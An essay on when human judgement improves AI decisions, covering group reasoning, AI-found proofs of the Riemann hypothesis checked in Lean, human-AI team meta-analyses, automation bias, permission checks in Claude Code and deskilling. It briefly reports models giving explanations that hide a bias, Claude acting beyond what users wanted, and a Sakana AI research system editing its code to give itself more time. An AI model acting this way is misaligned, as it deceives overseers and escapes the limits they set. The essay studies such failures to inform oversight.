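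Ambardekar also repeats a more dramatic claim about the Cognitive Reflection Test, which has three questions with tempting wrong answers. One question asks how long 100 machines take to make 100 widgets if 5 machines make 5 widgets in 5 minutes. The answer is 5 minutes. When people take the test alone, 83 per cent get at least one question wrong, but in groups of three or more, supposedly nobody does. It is hard to believe that every group gets a perfect score, and the claim comes from a popular book by the journalist David McRaney.

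The theory about evolution is difficult to test, but the results for groups don't depend on it. However, those results vary with the kind of question. Once someone points out what a vowel behind the 7 would mean, everyone can see that the 7 matters, so groups tend to settle on the right answer. Moral and political arguments rarely end that way. Ambardekar credits decades of public debate with turning British opinion against slavery, but admits that fierce debates in Congress did not prevent the American Civil War. Groups of like-minded people can also talk each other into more extreme views. Ambardekar therefore claims only that people reflect better together than alone under good conditions, such as a moderate range of opinions, and leaves open how common those conditions are.

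### Would it be better not to think?

If conscious reasoning mostly rationalises, people might do better to let an answer come to them. In 2006, the psychologist Ap Dijksterhuis and colleagues seemed to show this for complicated choices. Students read 12 facts about each of four imaginary cars. Some then thought about the cars for four minutes, while others spent the time solving anagrams. About 60 per cent of the anagram solvers picked the car with the most good features, compared with about a quarter of those who had thought about the cars. The researchers concluded that people should think consciously about simple purchases and leave complex ones to unconscious thought.

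The finding came from groups of only about 20 students, so each student's choice moved a group's result by about five percentage points. When Mark Nieuwenstein and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2015 with 399 people, under the conditions that supporters of the theory considered most favourable, they found no advantage for distraction. They also combined the earlier studies and found that the reported advantages came from small samples.

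The failure removes a striking argument against deliberation, but it doesn't show that four minutes of thought improves a choice. People may already form a view while reading the 12 facts about each car, and extra time might add little either way.

### Do these findings favour machines?

The experiments on introspection compared people with what they believed about themselves, not with machines, so they don't give advocates of replacement another reason to rely on AI. Evidence that a machine judges better has to come from comparisons like Meehl's and from measurements of the noise in experts' verdicts.

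AI systems can also give explanations that leave out what influenced them. In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues gave two language models multiple-choice questions, preceded by worked examples in which the right answer was always A. The models began to favour A, much as the shoppers favoured the stockings on the right, and wrote plausible arguments for it. Across this test and a similar one, the researchers read 426 explanations that supported a biased answer, and only one mentioned the bias. Those models are now very old, but the experiment still gives a reason to judge a model's answers by testing them rather than by how persuasive its explanations are. Models are also easier to test than people, because researchers can put the same question to a model a thousand times with the options in different orders, which nobody can do to a judge.

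The findings most clearly support criticism by somebody who didn't produce the answer. Another person can provide this, and perhaps an AI can too. A language model is trained on far more text than any colleague has read, and it doesn't get tired of arguing. But Mercier and Sperber's account requires a critic who pushes back. An assistant that agrees too readily would make its user more confident, just as solitary reflection does. Five copies of one model would also be a poor substitute for five people who disagree.

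### A proof that nobody yet understands

Mathematics is an unusually good place to test what human understanding adds, because a computer can check a proof completely without anyone following it. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is about how prime numbers are spread out. It is roughly that the number of primes up to n is close to what you would expect if each number x were prime with probability 1/ln x, with an error not much larger than √n. Up to a million, for example, the estimate is about 78,628 and the true count is 78,498. The difference is about 130, well below √1,000,000 = 1,000. Mathematicians had checked enormous numbers of cases, but this could not rule out an exception further on.

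The proof came as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can verify every logical step. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct. They had confirmed four things:

1. The formal statement really is the Riemann hypothesis. It was already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, and experts had examined it carefully.
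2. The code compiles. Dozens of people ran it and got the same result.
3. The code proves that statement and not some altered version. Two independent tools compared them.
4. The proof is valid. Several checking programs, by different people and in different programming languages, accepted it.

This procedure also shows how mathematicians deal with Kornblith's regress in practice. Lean is itself software, and past bugs have allowed "proofs" that 0 = 1. Two of the checkers therefore come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false proof. Those formal proofs assume set theory, so the checking still ends at an unchecked assumption. But a mistake would now have to get past several independent programs, whereas a person rereading their own argument alone has no independent check.

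On November 25, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines. The number theorist Rubinstein (2026) reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that it passed every check the next day, including those run by six separate checking programs.

Mathematicians had become certain of the result without anyone understanding the argument. Alpöge had guided the approach, but admitted to having little mastery of some of the mathematics that Claude used. According to Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, a version in ordinary language would run to about 60,000 pages. (Alpöge had first said 250,000, then called that a joke.)

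Human reading would have been a weaker check than Lean. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, another mathematician released Alessandro Masullo's 940-page proof of the same hypothesis, written without AI. Torres (2026) notes in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that an expert had been reading it for months. Within about eight hours of its release, people using AI models had reported problems. The computer scientist Aaronson (2026) observed in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that nobody had yet needed to retract an AI result with a Lean certificate, while several without one had failed.

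### What mathematicians still want

Aaronson also predicted that mathematicians would not be satisfied until they could explain and reconstruct the ideas for themselves, which will probably take years. In *After Math*, the philosophers De Toffoli and Duede (2026) describe what is missing by distinguishing logical proofs from intelligible ones. A logical proof is a chain of valid steps that a machine can check. An intelligible proof lets people grasp what makes the theorem true, explain it to each other, connect it with other results and use it to find new ones. The two used to arrive together, since nobody could write a very long logical proof without first having the ideas, but AI can now produce a logical proof without an intelligible one.

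In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, the mathematician Tao (2026) ranked three AI-assisted proofs by how well people had understood them. The first, about an ideal fluid, had a readable paper. The second, about a fluid with friction, had a rough paper whose general strategy was clear. The proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis came last because it had only code.

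People have started to close the gap with help from AI. Within two days of the announcement, Rubinstein had used three AI systems to draft a 265-page guide to the argument. The guide derives the Riemann hypothesis from one main inequality and reduces that inequality to 13 further claims in classical language, none of which it proves outright. A reader can therefore see the outline of an argument, but has to trust the Lean code for its hardest parts.

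A written explanation can also differ from the proof that the computer checked. Torres describes a paper in which Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen found that OpenAI's written proof about fluid flow did not match its Lean proof. The Lean code could be correct and the written explanation still be wrong, like the shoppers' explanations for their choice of stockings.

Even a written proof may be hard to follow. In October 2026, OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find approximate solutions to certain problems. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) quotes the first impression of Dana Moshkovitz, who is married to Aaronson and had worked on the conjecture for many years. Moshkovitz said the proof read like "something written by someone who's on psychedelics" and cited earlier work without explaining why it was relevant.

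### A proof that people have understood

The proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture shows what changes when experts work through an AI's argument. The startup Physical Superintelligence announced the proof in November 2026, after its research system found it with an Anthropic model. The conjecture is about formulas that take a long list of yes-or-no inputs and always give a number between 0 and 1, where each term multiplies at most d inputs together. It says that if such a formula's output varies noticeably, at least one input must have a fair amount of influence, meaning that changing it tends to change the output.

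In *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, Aaronson (2026) gave two reasons for believing the proof: it had a Lean certificate, and human experts had gone over it and understood it. Aaronson, who posed the conjecture with Andris Ambainis in 2009, had not yet understood the proof himself, so he was deferring to both a machine and other people.

Four of those experts wrote *Proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis Conjecture*. In it, Blanc, Docter and colleagues (2026) organise the argument into four main steps, relate each to earlier work, and accept a weaker numerical result to make the ideas clearer. They also used AI to prepare the paper. The exposition didn't make the theorem any more certain than Lean had, but other researchers can now try one of the four steps on a different problem, which is hard to do with millions of lines of code.

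Understanding also helps people see what a result means. Aaronson and Ambainis had shown why the conjecture would limit quantum computers. A quantum program that reads T inputs behaves like a formula with d no greater than 2T. An ordinary computer can find the most influential input, read it, and repeat until no remaining input matters much, at which point it can closely estimate the answer. So for yes-or-no questions about random data, the quantum program can't need vastly fewer reads. One computer scientist told 137,000 followers that the proof had killed "the dream of quantum supremacy". Anyone who had followed the reasoning could see that it hadn't, because the quantum method for factoring large numbers relies on data with a strong pattern.

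### How much the understanding matters

Mathematicians disagree about how to value the human understanding that a computer proof can leave out. Sanderson (2026), in *If math is more than proof*, reports a common view that proofs were always a stand-in for the real goal, human understanding, and proposes giving academic credit for good explanations as well as new proofs. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, puts the reliability of mathematics first, because science and civilisation depend on it. He also had a personal reason to care, because referees spent years checking the proof he announced in 1998 of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack balls, before reporting that they were 99 per cent certain it was correct. Hales and colleagues then spent over a decade producing a version that a computer could check completely.

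Understanding is useful while people make the next discovery. It would become less useful if AI systems could build on a proof without human help, as they increasingly can. It would still be valuable for its own sake, which resembles Hills's claim about moral understanding.

People still had one essential job in the Riemann case, which was to judge whether the formal statement captured the question mathematicians had been asking since 1859. A program can confirm that a proof matches a formal statement, but not that the statement expresses the intended question. That judgement was fairly easy here because the statement is short and experts had studied it for years.

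An AI's draft of a treaty or a hospital budget would be much harder to check than a mathematical proof. Nobody can define a good treaty in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, so no program could certify the draft. The people deciding whether to sign can look at how the AI's earlier advice turned out, if there is enough of it to judge. Otherwise they have to examine its reasons themselves, preferably with people who disagree with them.

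## Does a human check make automated decisions better?

Whoever signs a treaty or a budget that an AI drafted is the last check on it. Researchers can't run trials on treaties, but they have run hundreds of experiments in which people work with AI on smaller decisions, such as whether a hotel review is fake. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 106 of these experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each measured how well the people and the AI did separately and together.

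On average, the teams did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Vaccaro and colleagues put the results on one scale, Hedges' g, which apart from a small correction is

g = (teams' average score − comparison group's average score) / standard deviation of the scores

Across 370 comparisons between a human-AI team and the better of the human or the AI alone, g averaged −0.23. If scores follow a bell curve, a typical team would score below about 59 per cent of the results that the better one produced alone. But the same teams did better than unaided people (g = 0.64), and a typical team would outscore about 74 per cent of them. So the AI usually helped the people, but an organisation would have done better still by using only the better of the two.

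### Who is better alone

The results differed a lot with the kind of task, and even more with who was stronger.

| Experiments | Average g against the better of the two alone |
|---|---|
| People chose between fixed options | −0.27 |
| People created something, such as a text or an image | +0.19 |
| The AI was better alone | −0.54 |
| People were better alone | +0.46 |

The figure for creative tasks comes from only 34 comparisons and could be zero, though it is clearly higher than the figure for decisions. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that creative work is easier to divide, since a person can supply the idea and leave the machine to fill in the routine details. In most of the decision experiments, the AI gave a complete answer and the person then chose whether to accept it.

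Two tasks from one study, with the same screen layout and an equally accurate AI, show how much the person's skill matters. On fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73 per cent of the time, people 55 per cent and the two together 69 per cent. On pictures of birds, the AI was also right 73 per cent of the time, but people were right 81 per cent and the two together 90 per cent. If the person's mistakes and the AI's were unrelated, at least one of them would have had the right answer for about 88 per cent of the reviews and 95 per cent of the birds. People judging birds with the AI achieved most of that possible gain, while those judging reviews would have done better by always agreeing with the AI.

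Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to trust themselves. This is a guess, but it fits the fact that the more accurate a machine is, the more discerning a person must be to improve on it by overriding it. If the pattern holds, human checks will do more harm as AI improves, because there will be more decisions on which the AI does better alone.

The comparison is slightly unfair to the teams because it sets them against whichever performer did better, which depends partly on luck, while a hospital has to choose before seeing the results. The results also varied enormously, and Vaccaro and colleagues estimate that nearly all of that variation reflects real differences between experiments rather than chance. A particular hospital therefore can't infer much about its own case from the average of −0.23.

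### Newer systems, medicine and the courts

Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated the analysis for generative AI, covering 420 papers. AI agents did nearly all the work of finding and reading the papers and extracting the numbers. The results were similar, with human-AI teams doing better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone (g = −0.35, or −0.20 without the outlying experiments).

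Only 54 of the 451 experiments measured how the AI performed alone, so the rest can show whether AI helps people but not whether a human check improves the AI's decisions. The agents may also have made mistakes that went unnoticed, because people audited only 30 papers at each stage. The agents accepted only peer-reviewed work, which takes time to publish, so the AI systems tested will mostly be older than the ones people use now.

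In a 2024 trial, Ethan Goh and colleagues compared doctors working without GPT-4, doctors using it, and GPT-4 alone. The 50 American doctors diagnosed written cases. Those with GPT-4 scored 76 per cent and those without it 74 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored about 16 points higher than the unaided doctors. However, the researchers had prompted it carefully, and the cases were organised summaries of what somebody had already learned by questioning and examining the patient.

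In 2025, Eli Ben-Michael and colleagues reported an experiment in Dane County, Wisconsin, that randomized whether the judge saw a computed risk score before deciding on cash bail. Seeing the score did not make the judge's decisions more accurate, and following the score alone would generally have led to worse decisions than the judge made.

### Learning when to trust the AI

These experiments may not have given people a fair chance. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis. In a typical study, participants had a single session of about 30 cases, with no practice and no feedback on which answers were right. Only 10 of the papers included such feedback. Without it, people have little way of learning when to trust the AI.

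Berger and colleagues then compared results with and without feedback.

| | No feedback | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
| All comparisons | −0.17 | +0.12 |
| Comparisons where the AI explained its answers | −0.31 | +0.30 |

Explanations seem to help only people who get feedback that lets them find out whether the explanations were good, but the evidence is thin. The estimate of +0.30 comes from 24 comparisons, and its plausible range runs from −0.18 to 0.48. None of the studies assigned feedback at random, so the studies that gave it may have differed from the rest in other ways.

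Feedback can also help in more than one way. In three studies with case-by-case records, Berger and colleagues found that people learned to follow a better-performing AI when they had informative signals about it. Someone who learns to stop overruling a better machine will raise the team's score to the machine's level, but not above it.

Many jobs resemble the experiments without feedback. A radiologist may not learn for months, if ever, that a scan showed a tumour, and a judge never learns what a jailed defendant would have done if released.

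### What people do when the AI is wrong

A human check is mainly meant to catch the machine's mistakes, so average performance can hide the cases that matter most. The usual worry is that people tend to follow a machine's output even when available evidence shows it is wrong, which psychologists call automation bias.

AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025) describes an experiment in which 450 nursing students and 12 nurses rated their concern about ten past intensive-care patients. Some participants saw an AI's estimate of how likely each patient was to need emergency attention. When the estimates were most accurate, participants distinguished emergencies from other cases 53 to 67 per cent better than they did unaided. When the estimates were most misleading, they did 96 to 120 per cent worse. A loss of 100 per cent means they could not tell the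 two apart, and a larger loss means they were more concerned about the non-emergencies than the emergencies. Misleading estimates worsened judgements even of patients whom nurses assessed easily without the AI. Highlighting the relevant data alongside the estimate made no significant difference.

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) call this kind of uncritical reliance "cognitive surrender". In three experiments, they gave 1,372 people puzzles with tempting wrong answers, like the one about machines making widgets. Participants could consult a chatbot, which the researchers had secretly instructed to give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong one to others.

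In the first experiment, 359 people attempted puzzles, some with access to a chatbot. Those without it got 46 per cent right. Those with it got 71 per cent right when it was set to be correct and about 31 per cent when it was set to be wrong. People who asked it and received a wrong answer adopted that answer about 80 per cent of the time. Access to the chatbot also raised average confidence from 65 to 77 per cent, although the chatbot was wrong about half the time.

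The 80 per cent figure probably overstates how much the chatbot misled people, because some of those who gave its wrong answers would have given them without it. Those answers were ones that people find tempting anyway, and people without the chatbot got more than half of the puzzles wrong.

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments in which 3,132 people answered hard questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a cartoon turtle, and could always decline to answer. In one experiment, people without AI declined 44 per cent of the time, and those who could ask an AI declined 3 per cent. In another, access to AI raised average confidence from 30 to 76, while correct answers fell from 28 to 10 per cent. The effect was just as strong when people saw the advice without asking for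 it.

This matters for human checks because a doctor who never admits to being unsure is less likely to order another test.

In both experiments, the AI was wrong far more often than a good system would be. Shaw and Nave designed their chatbot to fail about half the time. Marcoccia and colleagues chose questions that their model almost always got wrong, although several leading models often answered all but the hardest one correctly. The experiments are good evidence that people are bad at spotting a machine's mistakes, but we can't use them to estimate how many mistakes people will make with a system that is usually right.

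A rough calculation gives some idea. If the chatbot is right a share q of the time, and people behave as they did in Shaw and Nave's first experiment, their accuracy is

0.71q + 0.315(1 − q)

With q at 0.5, this comes to about 51 per cent, so even a chatbot that was wrong half the time left people slightly better off than the 46 per cent they managed alone. They would match that 46 per cent with a chatbot that was right about 36 per cent of the time. With one that was right 95 per cent of the time, they would reach only 69 per cent, largely because they didn't consult it on nearly half of the puzzles. People would presumably use such a chatbot more once they had seen how accurate it was. But on puzzles like these, they could lose more correct answers by ignoring a good adviser than by believing it when it is wrong. Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026),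 an article on the research, concedes that deferring may be entirely rational where AI is more accurate.

Rare mistakes may be harder to catch than common ones. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh (2026) argue that very reliable AI agents can be harder to oversee than unreliable ones because their users grow complacent. Someone who finds a mistake in every second answer has good reason to keep checking, but it takes unusual discipline to keep doing so after 200 correct answers in a row.

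### Should people bind themselves to defer?

In *Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich argues that some people should stop checking automated decisions. His argument is roughly as follows.

1. Human oversight requires people who are good at overseeing AI.
2. When an AI advises them, people often mistake hard cases for easy ones.
3. They therefore follow its advice least in the cases where it would help them most.
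4. People who recognise this weakness should commit in advance to defer to the AI, as Odysseus had his crew tie him to the mast before they sailed past the Sirens.
5. If they don't make that commitment, others may make it for them.

The third step has some independent support. The University of Milano-Bicocca's *AI gives us access to plenty of advice* (2026) summarises a study in which people gave their own judgement too much weight, even after learning how good they and their adviser were. They fell furthest short of the best possible result when the adviser was excellent. The university compares this to admitting that an expert usually knows more but insisting "not in this particular case".

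This can happen alongside automation bias, in which people trust the machine too much, if people are poor at telling good advice from bad. Shaw and Nave's participants accepted 93 per cent of the right answers they received and 80 per cent of the wrong ones, so their trust depended only slightly on whether the answer was correct. People like that will follow some bad advice and reject some good advice, and which mistake is more common will depend on how good the adviser is.

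The second step isn't true of everybody. The people who identified birds seem to have chosen well when to overrule the AI, and a promise to defer to it would have cut their accuracy from 90 to 73 per cent. Himmelreich accepts that people should be out of the loop only in some situations. The most obvious ones are those where a fair test has shown that overrides do more harm than good.

Cases outside the system's competence are a harder test. Suppose a hospital uses an AI to read 1,000 X-rays. Its developers tested it only on adults, but 100 of the patients are children. The table uses invented numbers to compare three rules.

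| Rule | Right on 900 adults | Right on 100 children | Total right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always follow the AI | 855 | 40 | 895 |
| Doctors may override any answer | 819 | 60 | 879 |
| Follow the AI for adults, and let doctors judge the children | 855 | 75 | 930 |

If the hospital considers only the first two rules, Himmelreich's advice is right, because free overriding loses more among the adults than it gains among the children. But the third rule beats both. It also fits the story of Odysseus better, since he had himself tied up only while passing the Sirens.

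The third rule works because a patient's age is on the record, so nobody has to recognise that the case is unusual. A rule for unforeseen problems, such as a new kind of implant that causes the AI to make errors, is much harder to write. Lange defends human control partly because people who remain responsible are ready to step in when a case falls outside the system's field. Himmelreich can reply that people who mistake hard cases for easy ones may not notice the strange ones either.

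As a compromise, a doctor could break the commitment by naming a specific fact that the AI didn't have and getting a second doctor to agree. This would be slower than letting doctors override the AI freely, but it would stop most overrides based only on a feeling of confidence. The commitment should also lapse whenever the developer updates the system, because the system's record comes from the old version.

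The fifth step needs a separate defence because a hospital that forbids its doctors to override automated decisions is restraining other people, while Odysseus restrained only himself. But bad overrides harm patients, so the hospital has a better reason to interfere than it would if the doctors were risking only their own health.

### Approving 93 per cent of requests

Programmers who use Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, can make dozens or hundreds of small checks a day. In its original default setting, the assistant asks permission before it runs a command or changes a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users approve 93 per cent of these requests, but doesn't specify whose requests the company counted or over what period. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* put the rate at 97 per cent.

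Neither figure shows whether users are careless or nearly all the requests were safe, and the same is true of the doctor who approves 98 of 100 recommendations. To find out whether users are checking, someone has to slip in a request they should refuse.

Anthropic tested whether people catch dangerous commands, using 1,053 paid testers. During a coding session, the researchers replaced one permission request with a request to run a clearly dangerous command, which would not run even if the tester approved it. They also gave the same commands to an automatic check, a separate AI model that reviews each action. The table is calculated from the published counts.

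| | Automatic check blocked it | Automatic check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6 per cent of the dangerous commands, and the automatic check caught 89 per cent. The testers caught only 6 that the automatic check missed, while the check caught 800 that the testers missed. The testers also got worse during a session, refusing about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early on but only about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests.

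This is much better evidence than the approval rate, but it comes from a company testing its own product, in an article announcing that the product would become the default. The testers also weren't working on their own projects, and a programmer about to delete a month of their own work might read more carefully.

The automatic check also did less well on real mistakes. In Anthropic's test, an earlier version missed 17 per cent of 52 actions in which Claude had gone beyond what its user wanted. The company called switching to the automatic check "arguably a regression" for someone who already reviews every action carefully. It still recommends that people review Claude's actions themselves before high-stakes changes to working systems.

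Users behave quite differently when Claude shows them a plan for the whole task, and reject 39 per cent of the plans. Some of them may have changed their minds about the task. But users are well placed to judge whether a plan matches what they want, and they don't have to do it 50 times in an afternoon.

### Better checks, and what they cost

Passi and Singh, who studied the use of AI agents in a biology laboratory, list four things a checker needs: knowledge of what the system can and can't do, a view of what it is doing, control over it, and the chance to step in before the damage is done. A pause button provides only one of these. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025) warns that just including a person is unlikely to prevent harmful outcomes and shouldn't be used to avoid accountability for them.

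One way to make people think is to have them answer before they see what the AI says. In 2021, Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested this and similar designs on 199 people who were choosing healthier ingredients for meals. Those who had to decide first, wait for the AI's suggestion or ask for it relied less on bad suggestions than those who saw a suggestion and an explanation straight away. But people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that worked best, so apps that use those designs may lose users.

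Answering before seeing the AI's answer takes time, since the person has to do the whole task. It protects people from following the AI too readily, but those who give their own opinion too much weight may cling to it even more once they have written it down. A hospital can avoid this by having the doctor and the AI each record an answer, and automatically sending every disagreement for another test or a second opinion. The first doctor's opinion still counts, but that doctor doesn't decide when to overrule the AI.

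A quicker method is to ask the user a pointed question. In one design from *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), users see an AI's plan for a writing task, choose its most critical step, and consider how the outcome might change if that step failed. This could suit people who can't write their own plan to compare with the AI's, but it is easier to fake because no answer counts as wrong.

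Paying people for accuracy and giving them immediate feedback also seems to help. In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer and were told at once whether they had been right. They rejected 42 per cent of the chatbot's wrong answers, against 20 per cent in the group without money or feedback. They also accepted slightly more of its right answers, so they had become more discerning, not just more suspicious. They still followed most of its wrong answers. In one experiment by Marcoccia and colleagues, where people gained or lost 10 cents per answer but got no immediate feedback, those with AI said "I don't know" 8 per cent of the time instead of 2 per cent.

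When it takes months to learn whether a decision was right, an organisation can plant mistakes among the decisions being checked and tell reviewers straight away whether they caught them. Airports similarly insert pictures of weapons into the X-ray images that security staff examine. Planted mistakes take up staff time and must be harmless if missed, but they can be used to measure whether the check works, which an approval rate cannot.

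Dividing the work between people and AI may be more promising than having a person check all of it. In Vaccaro and colleagues' 2026 analysis, teams did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, although the researchers warn that this is only a correlation. A large Swedish trial of breast screening, which Veronica Hernström and colleagues reported in 2025, gives stronger evidence. An AI sorted the scans of about 53,000 women by risk and marked suspicious areas. Two radiologists read each of the highest-risk scans, and one read each of the others. A similar number of women had the usual screening, in which two radiologists read every scan. Screening with AI detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for the usual screening, and radiologists did 44 per cent fewer readings.

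The trial shows that a hospital can reduce human checking and still find more cancers, as long as it chooses carefully which scans get a second look. But no group in the trial had the AI working alone, so we can't tell how much the radiologists added.

If an AI agent takes hundreds of small steps, having a person review each one would remove most of the reason for using it. People could instead approve the plan and leave the individual steps to an automatic check. But an agent can depart from a sensible plan while carrying it out. Passi and Singh describe an AI system for scientific research, built by Sakana AI, whose experiments ran past a time limit. The system tried to edit the code to give itself more time rather than make the experiments faster, and someone who had read only the plan would not have known.

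## Does relying on AI weaken the ability to judge?

People have to be able to read the code an AI agent writes to notice that it has quietly given itself more time, and those who let agents write their code get less practice at reading it. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) described the same problem in industrial plants and aircraft.

### The machine takes the routine work

Engineers automate what they know how to automate and leave people to do the rest. In the plants Bainbridge discussed, the rest was watching the machine and taking over when it failed.

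1. Skills fade without use. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level with a few smooth adjustments, but one who is out of practice overshoots and has to keep correcting.
2. Knowledge fades too. People quickly recall only what they often use, and they learn how a plant behaves by acting on it and seeing what happens.
3. Automation removes the routine work that gave operators this practice.
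4. Operators have to take over when something has gone wrong, which calls for more skill than usual.
5. So automation makes people worse at the very cases it leaves to them.

Even a skilled operator may not be ready to take over in an emergency, because there isn't time to get a feel for what the process is doing. Operators who ran plants by hand sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to do this.

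Bainbridge also reported a concern that the automated plants of the time relied on people who had once run them by hand, and that the next generation would never have those skills. Deskilling means losing an ability, which is different from never acquiring it, and showing that either has happened requires different evidence.

We can't tell from the argument which skills fade or how fast. In 2014, Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a simulator and found that their hand-flying had held up fairly well, even among those who rarely practised it. The pilots had more trouble with the thinking involved, such as keeping track of the plane's position without a map display or recognising that an instrument had failed.

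### AI agents and their overseers

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, August 2026) extends Bainbridge's argument to AI agents, which carry out many steps on a user's behalf. The paper sums up the argument as "oversight degrades the overseer".

A plant operator watched a process with a known correct state, but an AI agent's user has to follow the agent's plans, tool choices and reports while doing their own work. The agent produces these faster than anyone can read them. The more users leave to the agent, the less often they look for evidence and the less they learn about the task. People new to the task may never learn enough to recognise the agent's mistakes.

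Mitchell and colleagues add a danger that arises when machines learn from their operators, which Bainbridge's machines didn't do. Developers often train AI systems on signs of user approval. If tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training could reward confident summaries and simplified plans that are easy to skim. Problems would then be even harder to spot, and users' approvals would become even less informative.

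One objection is that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns a document for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions for the user to authorise. That difference is real, but it doesn't show that people can't adapt. Nobody has measured the predicted training loop either, and developers can train agents against automatic tests, whose results don't depend on how alert the user is. The argument therefore depends mainly on whether using AI makes people less able.

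### Colonoscopies in Poland and Norway

The best-known evidence of deskilling comes from four Polish clinics. During a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In late 2021 the clinics introduced an AI system that marks possible growths on the screen. They used it on some days and not on others, so the same doctors still did some colonoscopies without it.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before and the three months after doctors began using it. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients before, and in 22.4 per cent of 648 patients after. All 19 doctors were experienced, with more than 2,000 colonoscopies each. Romańczyk told Fortune that the result was a surprise, and suspected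 that doctors had come to rely on the AI too much (Rogelberg, 2025).

A before-and-after comparison can't show that AI caused the fall, because other things changed that winter. Poland suspended its national screening programme on January 1, 2022, which let the clinics take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of procedures rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors may have looked less carefully, and the researchers had no record of how long each examination took. They adjusted for the patients' age and sex, but for more than a third of patients they didn't know the reason for the examination.

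The study also had no comparison group of clinics without AI. If detection at such clinics had fallen by 5 points over the same winter, AI could explain only about 1 point of the study's 6-point drop. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), the clinical AI researcher Venet Osmani likewise warned against concluding that AI alone was responsible.

The study's result is harder to interpret because doctors in the later period found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of patients with the AI switched on, which was also below the earlier 28.4 per cent. Either the doctors had lost more skill than the AI could make up for, or the later patients had fewer adenomas to find.

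A Norwegian trial found no such loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted the patients in whom a doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
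|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

After adjusting for differences between patients, the researchers found no significant change between the first and last phases in either group. But the experienced doctors' results are compatible with a fall to about 23 per cent, nearly as large as the Polish one. The inexperienced doctors gained experience over the two years, which could have hidden some loss of skill. This trial had no comparison group either.

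Both results could be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that AI may dull doctors' attention while they use it, and that the effect wears off after they stop. That would be more a lapse of habit than a lost skill, and much easier to repair. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in diagnosis, Sánchez (2026) classes the Polish finding as a signal for researchers to test, which seems right.

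### Learning with AI

Experiments on learning give better evidence about cause, because researchers can randomly assign who gets AI. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026), a study from Anthropic, gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with a code library they had never used. Half had an assistant based on GPT-4o that could write the full answer. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

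Programmers who had used AI averaged 50 per cent on a quiz, while those who hadn't averaged 67 per cent, according to Techzine's *AI coding tools hinder skill development, research shows*. The AI users didn't work significantly faster either, partly because some spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the AI. The gap in scores was widest for debugging, probably because the programmers without AI had run into more errors and had to fix them. Anthropic points out that people need skill like this to oversee AI.

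Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of the sessions and sorted the AI users by how they had worked.

| What they did with the AI | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had it find and fix their errors | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
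| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
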